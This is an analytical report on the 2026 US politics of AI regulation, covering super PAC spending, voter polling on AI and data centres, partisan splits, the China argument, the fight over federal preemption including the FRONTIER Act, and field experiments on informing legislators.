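Leading the Future had a success rate of 85%, compared with 59% for Public First. But it mostly supported candidates who were expected to win anyway, so its rate could have been almost as high even if its spending had no effect. As of October 26, only 31% of its general election spending had gone to competitive races.

Suppose candidates in safe seats win 95% of the time and candidates in competitive seats win 40%, with or without super PAC support. The split between safe and competitive seats below is invented, but the totals match the number of candidates each network backed.

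| | Safe seats | Competitive seats | Expected wins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with 48 candidates | 40 | 8 | 41.2 | 86% |
| Group with 17 candidates | 5 | 12 | 9.6 | 56% |

Super PACs' success rate also depends on whether an analyst counts races or dollars. In *Election results*, an election-night snapshot that combines crypto and AI money, White found that super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 primaries, or 91%. But only 72% of the dollars were on the winning side, because the groups spent heavily in some of the races they lost.

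A safe incumbent who does not need the money may still be worth supporting. Members who win easily stay in Congress for years and may take a call from a group that helped them. The group also needs fewer allies to block bills than to pass them. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so 41 senators can block one.

Some winners have not adopted the positions of the groups that supported them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California got nearly $600,000 and spoke of preserving "innovation and competitiveness", which is closer to what the network wants, but he may have held that view before it spent anything.

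To measure influence, researchers would have to look at what legislators do after a colleague is attacked. They could compare members who have reason to fear an expensive primary with members who don't, and count how often each group sponsored AI safety bills before and after Bores lost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sponsorship fell from 30% to 20% among the vulnerable members and from 30% to 28% among the secure ones. The estimated effect of the threat would be

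(20 − 30) − (28 − 30) = −8 percentage points

Even this comparison could mislead, because Public First's money might have reassured some of the vulnerable members, and voters' anger about data centres grew at the same time. Some legislators may also have dropped their bills in August 2025, when Leading the Future announced its plans, in which case the comparison would start too late. Interviews with staff about bills that legislators never introduced might reveal some of those cases.

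Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, as saying that the group wanted to keep legislators from "sticking their necks out" on AI safety. That aim is plausible, given the model the group copied, but legislators may not have been intimidated.

### What voters think about AI

Polls in the last months of the campaign consistently found voters wary of AI. AP-NORC and Ipsos asked about AI in general. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) covers the AP-NORC survey, and Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) summarises the Ipsos survey, which was for ABC and the Washington Post. CNBC asked about a pause and about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

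| Poll (2026) | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% "too fast" |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |
| CNBC | Should companies pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules? | 52% pause, 32% continue |
| CNBC | Would you oppose an AI data centre within 10 miles of your home? | 63% would |
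| NBC exit poll, November | Will AI harm society more than it helps? | Two thirds said yes |

The wording makes some of these answers easy to give. A pause "until Congress passes rules" sounds temporary and reasonable, and the question as reported doesn't mention any downside, such as slower medical research or China taking the lead in AI. People may also want less than a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

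Legislators also can't tell from a rule's support in a poll whether the rule will affect how anyone votes. Political scientists use the term "salience" for how much an issue matters to voters when they choose whom to support. A proposal can have 70% support and almost no salience if those supporters base their votes on other issues.

Exit polls give conflicting impressions of AI's salience because their questions differ. In an early NBC exit poll, reported in Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*, 39% of voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, 32% the state of democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% climate. These add up to 100%, so AI does not seem to have been an option. Even if it had been, it probably would not have done very well, since health care got only 8%.

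By contrast, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in the CBS exit poll called data centres at least a major factor in their vote. Voters could also say this about prices and immigration, so the question overstates how many votes data centres decided. The NBC question understates that number, because a voter's fourth most important issue can still settle a close choice.

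The deterrence model depends on low salience, because voters who mildly favour rules for frontier models vote on prices instead. When an issue becomes salient, legislators calculate differently. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. He works for a progressive advocacy group and would like this to be true, but the data centre results give his claim some support.

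### Data centres, bills, jobs or safety?

Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centre construction, in places as different as California, Kansas and North Dakota. Ballot measures are good evidence because they separate the issue from the candidates, much as they did for the disaster prevention measures that Gilens and colleagues studied. But the places that voted are not a random sample, because opponents of data centres get measures onto the ballot where people are already angry. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that most ballots had no such measure.

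A survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026 asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by the researchers who ran it, gives these results:

| Reason for opposing data centres | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment, such as water use | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
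| Distrust of AI and the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

HR NEWS says the backlash is more about electric bills than abstract fears. In this survey, slightly more people mentioned distrust of AI than bills, and the environment came well ahead of both. Distrust of AI is broader than concern about safety, although one respondent wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a large scale.

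The survey asked about data centres, so it can't show how much jobs mattered. Someone who fears losing work to AI might not object to a data centre. Sledge reports that outrage over both data centres and the threat to jobs grew during the year. CBS also found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. Local fights over data centres may therefore give people a way to vote on AI as a whole, or people who dislike data centres may have come to dislike AI.

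There is much less evidence that frontier safety moved votes, though some candidates did talk about it. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, mentioned the risk of human extinction in his victory speech, but he combined it with an attack on technology billionaires and their bunkers. Because he raised safety and inequality together, nobody can tell which one the audience liked.

Advertisers could test which messages sway voters by showing randomly chosen groups an advertisement about extinction, electricity bills or jobs, or none at all, and comparing which candidate each group preferred. The public evidence from 2026 is mostly strategists' impressions. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had not resonated where it needed to. In Ohio, a group linked to Leading the Future spent at least $2.5 million on advertisements about the electricians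 and engineers that data centres employ. Brown, who had campaigned against data centres, still won there, though the advertisements might have reduced his margin.

The easiest way for an official to respond to these voters is to restrict data centres. A governor can pause construction or make the companies pay for new power lines, and voters will see the result. A requirement to test frontier models does nothing about noise or water. A construction limit could slow AI development if enough states adopted one, but companies could also just build elsewhere.

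### Does backing AI regulation win elections?

After the election, supporters of regulation claimed that elections push officials toward restriction. Bores told Miller and colleagues that allying with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a Hart Research poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, the advocacy group that publicised the poll, has an interest in the result.

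Many Democrats who attacked data centres would have won without mentioning them, however, because voters favoured their party on most issues in 2026. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that NBC's exit poll had Democrats ahead on every issue except immigration. They gained seven Senate seats and control of the chamber. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on President Trump and found that voters were unhappy about inflation, tariffs and the war with Iran.

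Graham's defeat is less striking given that swing. Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. Graham got 46.5% of the vote, so she lost by at most 7 points, a swing of at most 25. In Texas, the Democratic Senate candidate won by about 12 points where Trump had won by 14, a swing of about 26. In Ohio, where Brown made data centres a central issue, the swing was only about 16. Graham's loss therefore doesn't need a special explanation, but swings depend heavily on the candidates, so these numbers don't rule out an effect from data centres.

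The August survey is the best evidence that data centres helped Democrats. Opponents of data centres favoured the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and the association remained when the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But the researchers asked people about data centres and their voting plans at the same time, so the survey can't show which opinion came first. People who had already turned against Trump may have turned against data centres because he praised them.

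The effect appears smaller among Republican voters, who are a harder test. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data centre in their area, but most of them still voted for Republican candidates. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that several Republicans who wanted stricter AI rules lost too, despite Public First's support. In the closest races, most Republicans lost whichever network supported them, so a candidate's party seems to have mattered more than their position on AI.

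A better test would compare candidates of the same party who ran in similar districts and disagreed about AI. If Republicans who favoured regulation lost by three points less than other Republicans, the issue would have helped them even though they lost. Primaries also hold party constant, but the most expensive one in 2026 doesn't provide this comparison, because both Bores and the man who beat him campaigned on AI safety.

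## How do party lines and rivalry with China enter the decision?

A party gives its members reasons to support or oppose an AI bill that are unrelated to the bill's effects. Members who vote with their party keep the goodwill of its leaders and donors, while those who break with it may face a primary challenge. In the first years of AI legislation, however, neither party had a settled position.

### How a new issue becomes partisan

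*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studies that early period through a survey and four state laws. In December 2021, the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. Respondents resembled state legislators in general on sex and length of service, but 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% of all legislators. Nobody from California or Texas responded.

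| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Overall, 65% wanted to start regulating AI now instead of waiting, with no significant difference between the parties. They disagreed more about the government's role. For example, Republicans were 31 percentage points less likely to support legislation to build up the government's own AI expertise.

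The survey is stronger evidence where the parties disagree than where they seem to agree, because it included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. A gap between the parties had to reach roughly 18 points to be statistically significant, so the six-point gap on social and ethical risks could reflect no real difference or a difference of 20 points.

The survey also asked legislators how much they had heard about AI, how involved they had been in AI policy, and whether expert information, contacts or stories would help them most. The paper does not report their answers, and no question tested what they knew.

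Jacobson and colleagues name four things that could trigger a partisan split: how a bill's supporters define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy area the bill falls into. The case studies illustrate all four.

In Idaho in 2019, Republican representative Chaney sponsored a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. The bill first required proof that the software was free of bias. One colleague denied that racial bias existed, and a lawyer for criminal defence attorneys argued that the existing bail system was the real injustice. Chaney then dropped the bias requirement and emphasised that nobody could see how the "black box" software worked. The amended bill opened the software's documentation to the public, with no exception for trade secrets, and passed unanimously.

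The bail industry helped to draft the bill. Its members earn less when courts release defendants without bail, so they had a commercial reason to make the software less attractive. Republicans often listen to business, but in this case the organised business interest was an industry that AI threatened. The unanimous vote also had a drawback, because a rule that only requires disclosure of how software works may prevent less harm than one that requires the software to be unbiased.

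In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. In 2021, legislators considered an amendment that would make employers report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if AI alone decided whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, argued that notice alone might give employers cover for using AI without doing anything about discrimination. The parties may therefore have agreed on the 2019 law while already disagreeing about what should come next.

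Colorado's legislature passed AI laws in 2021 and 2022. The first dealt with discrimination in insurance pricing. Insurers and chambers of commerce testified on the opposite side from civil rights and consumer groups, and the vote followed party lines. The second paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans voted for it, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

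Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for moving an issue into a policy area where it will meet less resistance. Colorado's sponsors combined policing with education, which made the bill look less like an ordinary fight over criminal justice. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions. The testimony interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it turned a dispute about bail into one about how government uses software.

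The explanation is plausible, but the Colorado bills differed in subject, witnesses and opponents, so the comparison can't isolate any one trigger. The study also covers only bills that became law. Sponsors of failed bills may have tried the same tactics without success.

### How state legislators voted

A larger set of votes supports the same conclusion. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (2024), Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues analysed about 3,000 individual votes on AI bills from 2019 to 2022. They distinguished consumer protection bills, such as those against discriminatory algorithms, from other bills, most of which promoted economic development.

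Party made a clear difference to votes on AI consumer protection bills, where the estimated probability of a yes vote was 99.8% for Democrats and 84% for Republicans. On other AI bills, neither party nor ideology had a clear effect. This fits the case studies, where legislators disagreed more about discrimination and duties on business than about AI itself.

Parinandi and colleagues also found that AI votes became more partisan over the four years, and by 2022 they divided the parties more than the average vote on other subjects did. But the study covered only 32 final votes, about eight a year, so a few contested bills could have produced much of the trend. Final votes can also hide conflict, because leaders seldom schedule a vote they expect to lose.

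### The argument about China

In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). He said that companies could slow down voluntarily. The same week, Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for "decisive congressional action immediately" to slow AI and protect the public. At a Washington event, Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump adviser Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, both called for restrictions.

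For an official, the China argument is partly about blame. If a legislator votes for a testing requirement and a Chinese company later releases the best model, opponents can blame the vote whether or not the requirement slowed anyone down, because nobody can check what would have happened without it. In the decision formula, fear of this attack lowers E, the official's personal payoff, even if the official thinks the rule is cheap and useful.

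Fear of losing the AI race to China may not come from voters. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million public Twitter messages about AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and 2021. Public discussion seemed to shape how members talked about AI only on economic issues, not on geopolitics or ethics. Twitter users are not typical voters and the data predate ChatGPT, but the result suggests that members' interest in the AI race came from elsewhere, perhaps companies, security officials or each other.

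The China argument is also a factual claim, and it depends on how far ahead American developers are and how much a particular rule would slow them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they are eight months ahead and that both countries progress at the same speed. A rule that delays one release by a month costs at most a month of the lead. A rule that slows all American progress by 10% costs 1.2 months a year, so the lead would last

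8 ÷ (0.10 × 12) ≈ 6.7 years

A complete pause that China ignored would use up the lead in eight months, so the argument is strongest against the kind of moratorium Johnson was discussing. It is much weaker against a duty to publish a safety framework, which takes staff time but need not delay anything. Even for a pause, the calculation may overstate the loss, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to copy.

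Officials often warn that regulation will help China without showing that the rules they oppose would slow AI development at home. At a House hearing in May 2025, the Republican subcommittee chairman, Gus Bilirakis, warned that heavy-handed regulation risked handing AI leadership to China, which he described as "close on our heels" (Hendrix 2025, *Transcript*). If China is that close, a small delay matters more, but Bilirakis would still need to show that the rules would cause one.

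CCIA, a technology industry trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reports. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and concerns how quickly businesses adopt AI, not how quickly laboratories improve it.

Rivalry with China can also make officials stricter. Both Johnson and Jeffries supported adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Export limits are easier for a China hawk to support than safety tests because they slow China. Most of the cost falls on chip companies and their foreign customers.

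In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence". The talks could weaken the objection that China would ignore any limit, though they do not restrict either country. If both countries accepted similar limits and could check each other's compliance, the United States would lose little of its lead. Without a way to check, an official who relied on China's promise would still risk blame for being naive. In the short run, either side in Congress could use the talks. Supporters of a rule can present the rule as proof that America is serious, and opponents can say that the country should not give up anything before China does.

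### Who gets to regulate?

Congress's longest fight over AI has been about whether states may regulate it. The fight began in May 2025, when House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended the ban at the May hearing as a way to get everyone to negotiate, but said that nobody really wanted ten years and that he would love to see "months, not years". Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the ban "an unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry".

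In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. Opposition to the ban was weaker than that margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Supporters of preemption then tried other approaches.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ban in the budget bill | No enforcement for ten years | Senate removed it |
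| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and lost broadband money | Justice Department sued over Colorado's law |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Would give way to a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Needs a statute |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Three-year freeze | Led to a narrower bill |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new duties on developers in three areas | Under revision |
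| November 2026 | Trahan's outline for revising it | Only weaker laws give way | No full text by November 29 |

By June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan were working together on a draft. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against its freeze on state laws. Obernolte and Trahan then put some of the draft's provisions in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains.

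In return, the July text would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the companies that use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases. Trahan's November outline would change this to "floor preemption", in which a federal law replaces weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in place.

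If Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident and overrode all state deadlines, both New York's 72 hours and California's usual 15 days would disappear. If the federal deadline were only a minimum standard, New York's stricter deadline would survive but California's would not. Companies would still have to follow different rules in different states, which they wanted preemption to prevent. Courts might also struggle to decide which law is stronger if, for example, a state has a shorter deadline but counts fewer events as incidents.

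### Why the coalitions cross party lines

Republican leaders in the House support broad preemption, but many Republicans in the states do not want to lose power to Washington. Social conservatives have a further reason to oppose preemption. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a group that works on marriage and child welfare, told NPR that Texas, Florida and Utah had been holding technology companies to account while Congress did little. Many Democrats oppose preemption to protect their own states' consumer laws.

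Views on the Democratic side are mixed too. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, supported the federal moratorium after signing his state's AI Act. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a centre-left technology industry group, complained to NPR of "a creep of blue state laws" and wants mostly federal rules.

Utah had the clearest conflict within a party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026 with the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. It also required child protection plans for large chatbots. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate.

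In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary, 69.5% to 30.5%. The White House's opposition evidently didn't stop him from winning, but the result doesn't show that his AI bill helped, since primary voters may have cared about something else. He plans to bring the bill back. At a panel in December, he objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

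### The White House accord and the new Congress

President Trump has resisted anything that could hold back the AI industry, which he sees as vital to global competition and the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). His position is consistent with the voluntary White House accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord leaves room for later regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

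The accord lets Trump claim credit for acting on AI safety without opening himself to the charge of slowing the industry. It also gives Republicans in Congress an answer to worried voters. It could still make a law easier to pass, because companies that have promised to accept outside auditors will find it harder to argue that audits are impossible. AP quotes Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, as saying she is more optimistic about federal rules than she was a year ago.

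Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's consent, so investigations of AI companies are much more likely than major laws. Even if every Democrat votes for a bill, it will usually need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives if every member votes.

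Democrats also disagree about what to pass. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Ted Lieu wants developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed prompt reporting of serious incidents. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas a final law could include.

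Committee politics may slow them further. Jeffries declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority, Semafor reported in November. Control over an issue, like party standing, is a political incentive that has little to do with AI's risks.

### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Congressional leaders increasingly sound partisan. Johnson and Jeffries took opposite positions on whether Congress should slow AI, and Republicans mostly promoted innovation during their two years in control of Congress. Trahan may advance the revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. She needed Republican votes to pass a bill in the House before the election but no longer does. Many Democrats may prefer a stronger bill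 that Trump vetoes to a weaker one that he signs.

Other members still work across party lines. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a bill that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond when AI systems malfunction. But few members have had to choose between these projects and their party in a close vote, and joining a caucus carries little political risk.

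Whether AI regulation is partisan therefore depends on the issue. The parties have cooperated on chip exports and child safety, where rivalry with China or conservative social values favour restriction. They have divided more over discrimination, formal regulation of business, and federal limits on the pace of development. Frontier safety does not fit clearly into either group. Fiefia's bill shows that a Republican can support rules much like California's, and Democrats can still promote incident reporting to China hawks as a security measure.

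Votes on two versions of the FRONTIER Act would help clarify Republicans' objections. If Republicans accepted its audits in a version that overrides state laws but rejected them in one that keeps stronger state laws, they would mainly be objecting to different rules in different states. If they rejected both versions, they would be objecting to any regulation of frontier developers, and a compromise on preemption would not win them over.

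## Does giving officials information change what they do?

Researchers and campaigners who brief officials about AI hope that information can change decisions despite pressure from donors, voters and party leaders. Watching officials after a briefing is a poor way to find out, because if the advocacy group ControlAI briefs a politician who then supports its campaign, the politician might have supported it anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem with a field experiment, in which they randomly assign people in their normal setting to different treatments and compare what they do.

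Information can fail to change a law at several points. An official might never look at it, might look at it but not believe it, might believe it but keep the same public position, or might change position and lose the vote. Most experiments measure only one or two of these steps, and success at an early step is weak evidence of success at later ones.

### Emails about AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, measured attention, the first step toward changing what officials do. In late 2021, they worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly assigned the offices to six versions of the email, which combined three kinds of content with two frames (the aspect of an issue that a message puts first).

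In Schiff and Schiff's experiment, some legislative offices received an email with a narrative, such as the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received neutral, factual information with fact sheets. The control group received only some background on a think tank and a link to its website. The study used two frames, one emphasising economic and geopolitical competition and the other social and ethical effects. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar in December. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it.

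Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control email, and narratives raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective, which surprised them because AI is so technical. They also report that the two frames did as well as each other in both parties.

These are relative increases, and neither the paper's abstract nor the researchers' article about it gives the underlying rates. An organisation deciding whether to hire someone to write such emails would want to know those rates, because they determine how many more offices would engage. If the three kinds of content went to groups of equal size, each group had about 2,430 offices. A 34% increase would then add about eight offices if 1% of the control group engaged, and about 83 if 10% did.

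The comparison offices also received an email, but with different content, so the percentages measure the difference the content made to engagement, not the effect of getting an email rather than nothing.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more with the emails, as did offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most, yet they responded less. But the researchers could not randomly assign offices to a type of legislature, so something else about these states might explain the differences, and well-staffed offices may simply have had more time to click.

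Clicking on a link is also a very small commitment, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone's beliefs about AI changed or whether anyone sponsored or voted for a bill. Someone who clicked on the story of Williams's arrest may have formed a strong view of facial recognition without learning which rule would have prevented the mistake. Narratives might therefore attract as much attention as expert information but be less helpful to legislators choosing between rules.

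Email trials on other subjects are another reason not to confuse attention with persuasion. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four randomised trials that sent fact sheets on subjects such as COVID-19 and police violence to state legislators and to state and federal staff. The two tactics that most often improved engagement were putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by their committee. A name in a subject line contains no argument, so it can get a message more clicks without making it more convincing.

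Another set of trials, on substance use, supports the result about narratives. Researchers sent 5,946 to 11,212 emails in each trial, according to Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*. In the first two, legislators clicked on a fact sheet significantly more often when the sender included a story about their own experience or reasons for studying the subject.

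The AI emails went out a year before ChatGPT, when AI was a minor issue in most states and, as Jacobson and colleagues note, policymaking on it still appeared bipartisan. A legislator who now gets several emails a week about AI may ignore one that would have seemed new in 2021. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), which runs to April 2026, lists no journal article reporting a second experiment on legislators and AI. Evidence of what officials do with information after the first click has to come from experiments on other subjects.

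### From attention to belief

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with local governments in Brazil. The first tested whether research on programmes for young children changed the beliefs of 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities.

The officials worked privately on tablets. They first estimated how much such a programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. The tablet then showed them the location and sample size of a real study, chosen at random from four, and let them bid for its result. They bid with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36, although the figure depends on how the researchers converted tickets to dollars. Officials who saw the result then made a new estimate. Some saw it without giving up any tickets, so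 the experiment's findings don't depend only on officials who were keen enough to give them up.

On average, officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the result of the study they read about. An official who expected a gain of 12 points and read about a study that found 6 would have lowered the estimate to about 10. Roughly a quarter of officials did not change their estimates at all. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials discounted results that contradicted their earlier views or favoured good news about the programme over bad.

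The officials trusted large studies more than small ones, but not by as much as they should have. Under standard assumptions, the ratio of the weight someone gives a study to the weight they give their own earlier estimate should rise in proportion to the number of people in the study. The Colombian study was 10.9 times as large as one from Jamaica, but the officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high. They may have trusted the small study too much, the large one too little, or both. If officials treat evidence about AI the same way, one striking test of a single model could influence them nearly as much as a careful comparison of many models.

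In *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025), Adam Zelizer, Patricia Kirkland and Elizabeth Dorssom report that American legislators had inaccurate and biased beliefs about what bills would cost. When legislators received expert research on the costs, their beliefs became more accurate and their positions on the bills became more closely related to those beliefs. Legislators and a large sample of the public knew and learned similar amounts.

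By the time legislators voted, however, they seemed to base their decisions on accurate beliefs. Zelizer and his co-authors attribute this to the legislative process, which supplies information before a vote, rather than to any special skill among legislators. A survey in which officials know little about a bill may therefore understate how much they will know when they vote on it.

Unlike these two studies, *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2022) focused on research that one party would find awkward. It was a national survey experiment that presented local and state policymakers in the United States with established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings were chosen to be uncomfortable for Democrats and others for Republicans. In both cases, policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences toward the evidence. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to brief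 officials on a partisan subject, though officials risk nothing by stating a preference in a survey.

### When politicians misread the numbers

A Danish experiment found much more resistance. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues emailed all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors in November 2014, and 954 responded. Some saw these invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and had to say which school performed better. The survey did not include the last column.

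| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 | 77% |
| Private school | 47 | 9 | 84% |

Danish politicians argue constantly about whether private companies should provide public services. Baekgaard and colleagues asked councillors for their views on this, then showed them figures on parents' satisfaction with a public and a private school. In one version, the private school did better, but a councillor who looked only at the number of satisfied parents would choose the public one. Other councillors saw the figures swapped, or saw the schools labelled A and B. A parallel experiment used road maintenance.

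When the table used only letters as labels, 73% to 77% of councillors chose correctly, and their views on privatisation made no significant difference. When the labels were "public" and "private", 84% to 98% of those whose views fitted the figures chose correctly, but 38% to 61% of those whose views conflicted most with the figures did. The labels had a statistically significant effect in three of the four comparisons. Ordinary Danes who took the same survey two years later showed a similar, slightly weaker bias.

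In a third experiment, Baekgaard and colleagues gave councillors one, three or five rows of figures on patients' recovery, all favouring the same provider by about the same margin. Councillors' prior views seemed to matter more when they saw more rows, although the researchers had expected more evidence to force them to accept what the figures showed. The evidence for this is weaker than for the basic bias, since only one of the four relevant comparisons among politicians, between five rows and one when the private provider did better, was statistically significant. The extra rows also repeated the same pattern for other injuries, so they gave councillors more to read without strengthening the case against their view.

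It may also be difficult to train politicians out of this bias. According to *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, politicians resist attempts to reduce it more than the general public does. But two of the Danish researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, argue in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that evidence should eventually affect politicians' attitudes even if it has no effect at first, because few politicians can stay credible if they keep denying unambiguous evidence.

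The Danish result need not contradict the Brazilian one, because the politicians had different tasks in the two experiments. The Brazilian officials read a finding that researchers had already worked out, on a subject that need not divide them by ideology. The Danish councillors had to work out the finding themselves, from labels that recalled an old political argument. A councillor who dislikes private schools might recheck the arithmetic only if the private school seems to do better.

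Lee's experiment helps separate the two explanations. The policymakers in it accepted findings that were awkward for their party when he told them what experts had concluded. This suggests the room for interpretation matters at least as much as the politics, although the countries, questions and subjects also differed. A table of a model's test scores leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and an official who thinks of AI safety as the other party's cause could misread it in good faith. A plain statement of what the scores mean, from someone the official trusts, seems more likely to work.

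### From belief to a public position

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) tested whether information changes the positions legislators take in public. He spent two years in an unnamed state legislature as an intern for its bipartisan Veterans Caucus. Over about a month, he briefed 76 legislators one to one on pending bills about veterans. He chose at random which bills to cover with each legislator, so he could compare the bills he had briefed them on with those he had not. The briefings were technical and non-partisan, and included a short research report.

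Legislators cosponsored 60% more often when Zelizer had briefed them on a bill. If they would have signed 100 times without briefings, they signed about 160 times with them. Zelizer infers that a lack of information had been preventing around 40% of possible cosponsorships:

(160 − 100) ÷ 160 = 0.375

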